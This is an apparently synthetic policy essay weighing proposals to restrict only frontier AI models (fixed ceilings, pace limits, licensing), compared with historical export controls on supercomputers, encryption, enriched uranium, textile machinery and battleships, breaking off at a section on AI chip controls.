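# Restricting only the most dangerous frontier of AI

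## The case for restricting only the frontier

Proposals to restrict frontier AI would limit only the most capable models. Supporters present them as a middle course between a general ban on AI development and no special rules. They often compare the idea with export controls, which require companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods to foreign buyers. Governments have used these controls to restrict sales of the most powerful computers while leaving ordinary ones on open sale. How well the comparison fits AI depends on which models are dangerous and which are valuable.

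### Models, training runs and the frontier

An AI model is a program that has learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by its developers. In a training run, developers feed text, images or other material through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and an automatic procedure corrects the weights whenever the output is wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that governments commissioned, reports that the main stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the single additions and multiplications that AI chips perform. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a hundred trillion trillion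 operations) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, which takes the figure from the same survey.

Inference is the computation a trained model does when someone gives it a question or a task. A company pays for training up front and then sells inference for as long as customers want it, so a rule against new training runs would not stop those sales. But training and inference are not cleanly separate. A model does better on hard problems when it gets more computation at the time of use to work through intermediate steps, and Bengio and colleagues credit a growing share of recent progress to this and to refinements made after the main stage of training.

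The frontier consists of the most capable models that exist or are in training at a given time, so what counts as frontier changes as models improve. People in policy debates also use the word for models above some fixed level of risk. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on regulating frontier AI in 2023, distinguished these two definitions. Both may cover the same models at first, but a model that was at the cutting edge in 2023 no longer is, and if it was dangerous then, it is probably dangerous now. A class defined by risk would in time include many models far behind the state of the art. Toner and Fist preferred the moving definition, which is also the ordinary sense of the word, but that definition leaves open what to do about an old model that can still do harm.

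AI is awkward to restrict because it is dual-use and appears to be a general-purpose technology. Economists use the second term for a technology, such as steam power or electricity, that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and leads to further inventions in the industries that adopt it. AI looks like one because a single model can summarise a contract, write software and help design a drug. Dual-use means that it has both civilian and military uses, or both helpful and harmful ones. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help the owner repair them or help a thief exploit them. Both uses rely on the same model weights, so a government cannot simply forbid the harmful model and permit the helpful one.

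### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the case for a narrow restriction runs like this:

1. The gravest danger from AI lies in a small part of it.
2. Governments can identify that part in advance.
3. Most of the benefit of AI lies outside that part.
4. So companies and states can accept a restriction on it, and governments can enforce one, as they have with export controls.

The claim about danger has the widest support. Governments meeting at Bletchley Park in 2023 declared that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the companies that a limit would bind, lists four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* singles out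 the ability to do AI research as the most worrying, because once AI can fully automate its own improvement, progress may become so fast that systems people can easily control give way to systems they cannot, with little time to respond.

Toner and Fist point out that harms such as algorithmic discrimination, disinformation and job losses do not come mainly from the most advanced systems. Supporters of narrow limits can accept this, since their premise concerns only the gravest dangers. Specialised scientific models are a harder case, because a much-improved descendant of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could pose serious risks without resembling the large general models that people usually mean by the frontier.

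Restricting only the most dangerous AI requires identifying it in advance, and proposals usually do this by training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. New abilities have tended to appear first in the models trained with the most compute, and compute is fairly easy to measure. Forethought adds that a high threshold would cover only a handful of companies, few enough for inspectors to watch closely. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that compute tracks danger. They know of no research showing that models above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in a 2024 California bill, are especially likely to cause catastrophe, and they cite o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They propose regulating the few large developers as companies, whatever the size of a given model,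 which would still be a narrow restriction.

The proposal is attractive because it claims to keep most of AI's benefits. The fullest defence of that claim is in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's long essay *Keep The Future Human*. Aguirre thinks humanity "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping short of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. He argues that people have barely begun to use the systems they already have, and that many of the most useful ones, such as those for recognising speech or predicting scientific results, are narrow and need far less computation than frontier systems. He adds that a researcher with good tools can do much of what an artificial researcher would do. He admits that cures for diseases would come later, and that this is a real loss. But if some great benefit does need more powerful AI, he argues, people can build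 it once they know how to do so safely, whereas a disaster can't be undone.

The option to wait is a good argument for caution. The argument that existing models still have unused potential seems weaker, because someone could have made it at any earlier stage. Amodei says that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Someone who had halted frontier development at the start of that period for this reason would have missed nearly all of what followed, even though the models of the time did have unused potential.

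Keep The Future Human's *How to not build AGI* compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Few companies make the chips, so a government could check compliance with a limit with their help. Forethought suggests that companies might accept a restriction because they could still earn large profits from AI that cannot do AI research. Countries outside an agreement would also have less reason to race if they could buy most advanced AI anyway. Both reasons assume that the benefit comes from AI outside the restriction.

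### The objection from centrality

That assumption may be wrong, because the frontier may be exactly where the profit and the military advantage lie. An exporter can live with a licence rule if the restricted item is a small part of what it sells. A limit on frontier AI would be harder to accept for a company whose customers pay for the best model on the market, or for an army that wants AI in order to be ahead of another army.

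Some of the evidence that governments and companies want frontier models comes from people who favour limits. Amodei takes Mythos Preview, one of his own company's models, as proof that AI models are now tools of national strategic consequence. He offers this as a reason for regulation, but it is just as much a reason for a government to want such a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage about Anthropic's decision to delay the main training stage of its next model by at least six weeks. In it, Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A chief executive has an interest in making his company's sacrifice look large, but a company that measures its lead in weeks still regards being at the frontier as necessary.

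The objection can hold even if most of AI's total benefit comes from models behind the frontier. Suppose nine-tenths of what AI does for the world comes from models at least a year old. A company that fell a year behind could still lose most of its customers, because they compare its product with a competitor's, not with having no AI at all. The same goes for a state that measures itself against a rival. So the third premise could be true for humanity as a whole but false for the companies and states whose consent the plan needs.

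If a rule binds every competitor at once, nobody falls behind, and much of the private loss disappears. A government can impose such a rule by law within its own country. Between rival states, the rule works only if each believes the other is keeping to the limit, and a state that expects a large advantage from cheating has more reason to cheat and to suspect the other of cheating. Even if everyone complies, the benefits of models behind the frontier depend partly on the frontier advancing, because next year's cheap models will have abilities that first appeared at this year's frontier.

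The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold. If the danger is spread widely through AI, even a perfectly enforced limit leaves most of it in the models that stay legal. If the danger is narrow but nobody can recognise it beforehand, regulators must either restrict many safe systems as well or keep the restriction narrow and miss some dangerous ones. If the benefit comes from the same part of AI as the danger, a restriction may still be right, because a great enough danger can justify losing a great benefit. But its supporters would then have to argue for giving up something valuable, and the narrow proposal was appealing because it avoided that. If the companies or states that matter refuse to comply, the limit restricts only the careful ones.

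If the four premises were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41 per cent. They are not independent, because most of the reasons for expecting consent depend on the claim about benefit. If that claim fails, the claim about consent probably fails too.

### Three ways to restrict the frontier

The losses from "restricting the frontier" also depend on which policy is meant. A fixed ceiling limits how large or how capable any model may be until someone deliberately changes it. Aguirre's version in Keep The Future Human starts at 10^27 FLOP for the computation behind any model's output, with a separate limit on how fast a model may run. The largest runs had probably only just passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, so this left room for growth, and little would have been lost at first. The losses grow over time because each year the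 world forgoes whatever lies above the ceiling, and nobody can say in advance what that is. Better methods also get more ability from the same computation, so models under the ceiling keep becoming more capable. Aguirre accepts that the limit may have to come down, which would restrict smaller developers too.

A pace limit restricts how fast the frontier may advance, delaying new models without forbidding them. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, describes several versions. In one, companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. In another, they must spend at least 70 per cent of their computation on serving outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research that they publish, which leaves 5 per cent for making models more capable. Under both versions, companies can keep selling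 their existing models. The drawback is lost time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may assist AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two months. That delay may matter a good deal to a patient who needs a new drug, while how much a company loses depends mostly on whether its competitors wait too.

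A licence granted after tests works more like aircraft certification, which is the precedent Amodei has in mind. Outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for his four dangers, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed. A developer whose model passes pays the testing fee, waits some weeks, and then sells the model at full strength, so frontier AI keeps advancing. Because only models that fail are restricted, a licence is the easiest design for industry to accept, but it makes the public's protection depend entirely on the quality of the tests. If the government controlled only release, a company could still use an unreleased model for its own AI research, where Forethought sees the greatest danger. Amodei's later proposals would let the government block internal use as well.

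AI's importance to companies and armed forces is therefore the strongest objection to a fixed ceiling, which would deny them more advanced systems for as long as it was in force. A pace limit would only delay each advance, and a licensing scheme would let them use any system that met its requirements.

### Who wants which limit

Amodei wants a narrow limit, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development deliberately. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, was among the signatories. In a quotation in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Ball says he has in mind a temporary slowdown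 to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

Others want a broader halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would stop frontier AI development worldwide, possibly for decades, and restrict research into better methods, while keeping current AI in use. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. He and Amodei disagree largely about how much time is needed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that even an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and that slowing down only in the United States therefore cannot be enough.

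Opponents of any limit at the frontier argue that regulators know too little to weigh the trade-offs well, a worry Amodei partly shares. They also argue that a country that holds itself back gives its rivals time to catch up. It is unclear how many companies take this view. The AI Daily Brief reports that Nvidia and Microsoft led a letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI (models that anyone can download and run), and that nearly every major technology company except Anthropic signed it. OpenAI signed it and also endorsed the letter on pacing.

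## Earlier technologies restricted at their most dangerous end

Export controls usually work through dual-use control lists, which governments have used since the early Cold War. American lists for fast computers and strong encryption are the closest precedents for a limit on frontier AI. Governments have also restricted some kinds of uranium enrichment, textile machinery and battleships while allowing others, with very different results.

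### How a control list works

*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes two American licensing systems. The State Department handles munitions. It approves each sale to a named customer and can refuse a sale even if the buyer could easily get the same thing elsewhere. The Commerce Department handles dual-use goods, and it has to weigh the military risk against foreign availability, meaning whether a foreign supplier would make the sale instead. Dual-use goods are controlled less strictly because armies also need vehicles, clothing and copying machines, and a government that blocked everything useful to an army would have little foreign trade left. For example, the United States let foreign airlines buy the Boeing 707 even though its air force flew versions of it as tankers and intelligence aircraft.

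For an entry on a dual-use list, officials set a threshold for something measurable, such as a computer's speed or the length of an encryption key. Exporters need a licence for products above the threshold, at least for some destinations. Officials then look at the buyer and the intended use. For fast computers going to China, for instance, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office in charge of the list, called for an end-user certificate and a report after shipment. Inspectors may later visit to check that the machine is where the buyer said it would be. Officials raise the threshold when foreign suppliers catch up or the product becomes too common to track.

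One country's export control list does little if its allies sell the same goods. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their lists through a committee called CoCom, in which members could block one another's exports. CoCom ended in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is voluntary, and a member may sell goods that another member has refused to sell.

*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998) gives three conditions for export controls on computers to work. Some important military problems must be impossible to solve well without the controlled machines. Some hostile country must have the skill to work on those problems. And the machines must have features that make them possible to control. A computer's measured performance is only a proxy for the danger, so a government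 can enforce a performance threshold perfectly and still fail to meet one of these conditions.

### High-performance computers

Around 1990 there were only a few supercomputers in the world, and American firms had made nearly all of them. The United States rated them by their maximum speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), the Commerce Department in 1992 required a licence to export any computer above 195 MTOPS. It raised the limit to 1,500 in 1994.

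In 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers for exports of high-performance computers. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan no longer needed a licence, and buyers in Latin America and much of Asia needed one only for computers above 10,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second). Iran, Iraq and North Korea could buy almost none. Most of the later argument was about tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

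| Date of decision | Licence needed for tier 3 above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years because ordinary computers kept reaching it. By 2004 a new desktop machine ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many home computers would have needed a licence for export to China under the 1996 rule. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes how officials chose the limit of August 2000. They asked the computer industry what it expected to be selling in six months. The industry expected an eight-processor machine of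 about 26,000 MTOPS, and officials set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000.

The line was overtaken mostly by the mass market in processors, which American companies led. There was little foreign competition. In 1998 testimony, also titled *Export Controls*, GAO concluded that foreign suppliers had had no impact on American sales to tier 3 countries. Machines above 2,000 MTOPS did not seem to be available to those countries from foreign sources without restriction.

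Officials were now considering which speeds they could still control rather than which were dangerous, though the military uses had not become less dangerous. American engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS machine. A study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, and the president's report justifying the August 2000 increase dealt with only 22 of them.

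Buyers could also get around the limit by linking many small, unlicensed computers into a cluster. GAO reported that clusters built from readily available parts reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit then in force, and it called the control system ineffective. But officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because users had to do by hand much of what a supercomputer maker's software did automatically. When the limit rose to 190,000 MTOPS, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) objected that countries of concern could now buy machines they had had difficulty building for themselves. The earlier limit had therefore probably still hindered those countries, even though clusters could exceed it.

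The checks on buyers were weak too. After the United States refused to license computers for Russian nuclear work, Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM machines anyway and installed them at Arzamas-16, where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. Getting them moved to a commercial computing centre took two years of negotiation. In 1997, a Sun Microsystems computer turned up at an army institute in China, allegedly after a Hong Kong distributor had sold it without a licence. It went back to the United States. By January 2002, American inspectors were behind on roughly 700 visits.

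The control cost the industry very little, at least by the end. McLoughlin and Fergusson put American exports of computers and components at $24.0 billion in 2004, of which $780 million went to China. Licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software going to China came to about $35 million that fiscal year. The share of exports that needed a licence stayed small only because the government raised the limit whenever ordinary products came near it. In 2006 the government also replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops, after years of complaints that the old measure left out memory, clustering and connections between processors.

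### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. If the method is sound, an eavesdropper has to try the possible keys, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has about 65,000 times as many. Key length therefore looked ideal for a control list, because it was exact and anyone could check it.

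Until the 1990s the United States classed nearly all encryption as a munition. In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the Commerce Department agreed with a software company, RSA Data Security, on quick export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* lists the steps by which the limit then rose. From 1996 a company could export 56-bit products if it promised to develop, within two years, a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In 1998 the government dropped that condition. In January 2000 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Administration Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy* (2000) announced that companies could export products with keys of any length to non-government buyers after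 a technical review. Seven countries that Washington classed as supporters of terrorism remained excluded.

Key length did not separate military from civilian use. Diffie and Landau compare the attempt to sorting guns by calibre, which works because hunters don't need artillery, whereas a bank moving a billion dollars needs encryption as strong as a general does. As trade moved onto the internet, millions of ordinary customers came to need the strong encryption that the list reserved for armies, and the typical American computer company was making more than half its sales abroad.

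Software was also hard to keep in the country. The programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy, an email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. MIT Press printed its source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read easily, and the government did not try to stop its publication. A grand jury investigated for more than a year and then dropped the matter.

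While the export controls lasted, many companies sold the weak version of their products at home as well, because making two versions was expensive. Diffie and Landau think the controls were remarkably effective at holding back encryption inside the United States. That may have been a success for the NSA, but it left lasting weaknesses in everyone else's security. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the short keys of the 1990s export rules.

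The United States kept some export controls on encryption after 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes a policy of reviewing products before sale, collecting reports afterwards, and still requiring a licence to export strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces. The government had largely stopped basing its controls on the strength of the product and based them on the customer instead.

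### Uranium enrichment

The enrichment threshold for uranium has lasted longest. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the element) that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons designers prefer about 90 per cent. Under international rules, uranium at or above 20 per cent counts as highly enriched and as material a state could use directly in a bomb. Below that level, a bomb would need an impractically large amount of uranium.

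Hardly any businesses want uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more. Some research reactors and producers of medical isotopes have used highly enriched uranium, but since 1978 the United States has helped many of them convert to lower grades. Some newer reactor designs need uranium enriched to more than 5 per cent, but still less than 20. The main demand above that limit comes from navies, and American and British submarines run on weapons-grade fuel. Electricity companies lose nothing by staying under 20 per cent, and supporters of a narrow limit on AI hope the same will be true of most AI users.

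Most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium is done before the material reaches 20 per cent enrichment. In a thousand atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. To reach 5 per cent, a plant has to remove about 860 of the others. Going on to 20 per cent means removing about 105 more, and going from there to 90 per cent only another 27 or so. The real calculation is more complicated but gives a similar result. A state with 5 per cent material has done roughly two-thirds of the separation work needed for weapons-grade uranium, and a state with 20 per cent material about nine-tenths. The same centrifuges do all of it, so a rule that applied only above 20 per cent would give very little warning. That is why inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also watch plants that never go near that level.

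The legal basis for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections. Exporting countries added controls on enrichment equipment after India's nuclear test in 1974. The restrictions have sometimes failed. A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s and later sold the technology to others. Iran agreed in 2015 to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for fifteen years. The United States left that agreement in 2018, Iran was enriching to 60 per cent by 2021, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites. Still, only nine states have nuclear weapons, up from about six in 1970 and far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s.

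### Textile machinery

Britain tried to keep a whole industry to itself. From 1719 Parliament penalised anyone who recruited skilled workers to go abroad, and between 1774 and the 1780s it banned exports of textile machines, tools and plans. These bans covered the machines on which the Industrial Revolution depended, not just an extreme end of the technology, and by about 1830 cotton goods made up around half the value of British exports.

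In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) treat Britain's bans on the emigration of craftsmen and the export of machinery as perhaps the closest precedent for restricting a technology as valuable as advanced AI. Citing the historian David Jeremy, they report that people kept smuggling out machines, drawings and craftsmen from the 1780s to the 1840s. The best-known emigrant, Samuel Slater, had learned the trade in an English cotton mill. He sailed to America in 1789 with the designs memorized, and by the end of 1790 he had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island. Parliament ended the emigration ban in 1824, began licensing some machinery exports in 1825, and repealed the remaining machinery bans in 1843.

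Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that Britain failed to meaningfully slow the spread of its technology. The smuggling shows that people evaded the bans, but the bans may still have caused some delay. Richard Arkwright patented his spinning machine in 1769, about twenty years before Slater got a copy working in America. Some of that gap must have come from war, scarce capital and a lack of skilled mechanics, and it is hard to say how much the law added. The bans evidently could not stop other countries from industrialising. People carried the knowledge in their heads, and foreign manufacturers would pay well for it.

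### Battleships

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all building bigger battleships, which none of them could comfortably afford. The Japanese government spent about a third of its budget on the navy in 1921. In February 1922 the three countries, together with France and Italy, signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers), Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, the signatories also agreed not to start building any capital ships for ten years.

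They kept to this to a surprising extent, scrapping both existing battleships and half-built ones. A battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide, so each navy had a fair idea of what the others were doing, even without inspectors.

The competition moved to smaller ships. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, and all five navies began building cruisers up to the maximum size. Some Italian and Japanese ships exceeded the tonnage limit by more than a thousand tons. A conference on cruisers failed in 1927, but in 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed on cruiser totals and extended the pause on building battleships to the end of 1936.

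The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 put its tightest limits on battleships and battlecruisers, which looked like the most dangerous weapons of the day. It also let navies turn some unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers, and the American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* and the Japanese *Akagi* all began as battlecruisers. Carriers had their own tonnage limits, but few admirals in 1922 expected them to matter more than battleships. Twenty years later, carriers decided the war in the Pacific. The treaty had helped navies build the ships that replaced the ones it restricted most.

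Many Japanese officers had resented the lower ratio from the start. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns, behind screens that hid its size.

### Denying others and restraining oneself

| Technology | Demand above the line | Who was restrained | How long the line held |
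|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Small, because the line kept moving up | Foreign buyers, mainly in tier 3 | About four years at most for any one limit |
| Encryption | Large once business moved online | Foreign buyers, and in practice many American ones | Under ten years for 40-bit and 56-bit limits |
| Enriched uranium | Very small outside navies | States without nuclear weapons | Since 1970, with breaches |
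| Textile machinery | Very large | Foreign manufacturers, British machine makers and craftsmen | About sixty years in law, much less in practice |
| Battleships | No commercial demand, strong military demand | The five navies that signed | Nearly fifteen years |

Five cases can't establish a general rule, and historians remember these partly because they make good stories. But commercial demand for technology above the limit seems to matter a great deal. The uranium limit has survived for decades, and almost no customers want uranium enriched beyond it. The limits on computers and encryption gave way when ordinary buyers wanted products that exceeded them. Battleships had no commercial buyers, and their limits failed for a political reason, when one signatory decided that the limits no longer served its interests.

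As the table shows, export controls deny a technology to other countries while the state that imposes them keeps using it. While the United States was restricting computer exports to China and Russia, it was using the world's fastest machines in its own weapons laboratories and spending $1.8 billion a year on research into high-performance computing. Britain likewise kept its own mills running. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons, though it commits them to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. American controls on advanced AI chips work the same way. A state that imposes such a control loses some export sales but stays ahead, so it has a strong reason to keep the control in place.

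Of the five cases, only the naval treaty limited its signatories' own most advanced weapons, though some Cold War missile treaties also did so. A ceiling on frontier AI would resemble these treaties, because the countries best able to enforce it are the ones that have the frontier models. The long history of export controls offers almost no evidence on whether those countries would limit themselves or trust their rivals to do the same.

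The two kinds of limit can also be hard for the country being asked to accept one to tell apart, because a limit that every party accepts in the same words can still keep one of them in second place. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have taken over all dangerous nuclear activities, eventually including America's own. The Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues' conclusion that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Japan came to see the naval ratios in much the same way.

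### What surveys of technological restraint found

In addition to the evidence from export controls and arms treaties, some researchers have looked for technologies that people could have developed but did not, to test the common belief that nobody ever gives up a useful technology.

Matthijs Maas, a scholar of law and technology, lists many possible examples of technological restraint in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). States considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States never built the ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller had in mind, which would have been some 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Several countries gave up radiological weapons, and treaties ended Vietnam-era weather-control programmes. Maas thinks such cases are more common than people realise, because histories give far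 less attention to weapons that nobody built.

AI Impacts, a research group, used a stricter standard, looking for cases where people passed up a large, identifiable benefit. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger. The first is geoengineering, here meaning releasing particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. It might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for $1 billion to $10 billion, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. The second is nuclear power, which several countries have blocked at a cost that can reach tens of billions of dollars a year. Safety rules have also made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. The third is medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Such trials might have brought Covid vaccines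 forward by more than a month, but researchers ran none until several vaccines had been approved by the usual route.

AI Impacts gives much of the credit to social norms backed by regulation. Regulators also face lopsided incentives, because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for blocking something that would have gone well.

The usual criticism of such lists is that many of the technologies were not very attractive anyway. A nuclear-powered aircraft was expensive as well as dangerous, and a ten-gigaton bomb had no obvious use. Maas accepts that in some of his cases decision-makers thought the technology was unworkable, too expensive or redundant, but he argues that in a few others the decisive motives seem to have been worry about the risks, treaty commitments or public pressure. The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are probably his best evidence, since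 nuclear weapons are known to work. But some governments stopped because an ally protected or pressured them. South Korea and Taiwan both gave up weapons programmes under American pressure, which looks more like one state denying another the technology than like self-restraint.

AI Impacts' three technologies would have been worth a great deal to humanity, but it is unclear who would have profited from them. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everybody a little, and a vaccine maker would not necessarily have earned more by finishing a month earlier. The group calls this the biggest reason to doubt its cases, and it expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than anyone could capture that of geoengineering or nuclear power. Chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, might be a better test because they were profitable and governments still phased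 them out, although their makers had substitutes to sell. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists them as a plausible case but does not investigate it.

Maas also says that restraint was easier in the past when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He judges all of these conditions to be absent or weaker for AI. The surveys show that restraint sometimes happens, but they provide much less evidence about restraining a product that many companies are already selling at a profit.

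### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

The nuclear precedent comes up most often in debates about AI, and many critics think it does more harm than good. AI Frontiers' commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (June 2025) gives three reasons. First, AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas nuclear fission has one use of overwhelming political importance and supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Second, AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, a scarce material that a few states can keep from the rest. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved many of them into China, and better methods reduce the number a developer needs. Finally, even a crude old bomb transforms a country's strategic position, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its quality. The commentary concludes that export controls on AI can delay the technology's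 spread but can't prevent it.

Hatz answers such critics using 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She grants most of the differences between the two technologies but argues that researchers mainly use the comparison in ways that don't depend on their being alike. Researchers borrow concepts, such as deterrence, for thinking about rivalry between states. They learn from failures like the Baruch Plan. They also point out that serious people once proposed putting a whole technology under international control, so that similar ideas for AI do not sound absurd. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful.

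This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but not of the argument that a limit on AI would be acceptable because the 20 per cent limit on uranium enrichment is. The uranium limit is easy to accept because almost all the civilian value lies below it. The argument requires the same to be true of AI, which the critics dispute.

If the value of AI is gradual, with each improvement bringing a further advantage, there is no natural place to stop, and a state always gains a little by going past the limit. But a state that stays under the limit keeps most of what it had, whereas a state that gives up the bomb loses everything the bomb did for it. A modest cap on AI might therefore be easier to agree to than nuclear disarmament, though perhaps harder to keep.

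Other writers compare AI regulation with nuclear arms control. Baker, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, studied how inspectors verified nuclear arms agreements. He thinks an AI agreement could become about as manageable to verify if checks focused on chips and governments developed the methods in advance. Erdil and Besiroglu are more pessimistic. They expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been patchy, more than the regulation of nuclear power, because AI promises far more wealth than nuclear energy did and possibly an overwhelming military advantage. They think rules on training and using AI may delay a huge acceleration of economic growth but are unlikely to prevent it. However, they are considering whether regulation can hold growth near its historical rate for several decades. Someone who wants a pace limit would count a delay of a few years as a success,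 and even the earlier controls that were most often evaded may have achieved that.

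## Export controls on AI chips and models

The United States has applied export controls to AI since October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced chips to China. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review critique of the policy, describes the controls as the defensive half of a strategy that also aimed to help American companies lead in the most advanced AI. The chips are the main equipment of a booming industry, so the history of these controls shows better than the computer controls of the 1990s whether a government can restrict something its own companies badly want to sell.

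### Few makers, many buyers

AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of multiplications at once, and developers need them to train and run models. People can copy a finished model quickly and carry training methods across a border in their heads, but only factories can make chips, and very few can make the best ones.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the AI supply chain with the nuclear one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, keeps a list of dual-use goods, each with between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading chips. By this count, AI chips should be easier to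 control than nuclear equipment. Belfield proposes using this concentration to support a treaty under which only countries with inspected AI rules could import the best chips. He accepts that the case would be much weaker if better methods, or training spread over many sites, made large concentrations of chips less important.

Because few companies make AI chips, a government has few sellers to stop, but this doesn't help it track where chips go after a legal sale. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, sells millions of them through server makers, resellers and cloud companies, whereas nuclear centrifuges have no such market. Several crucial suppliers are foreign, so the United States has relied on allies and on rules that claim authority over foreign goods made with American technology. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2024) wrote new rules of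 this kind for chipmaking equipment. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip.

### What the rules measure

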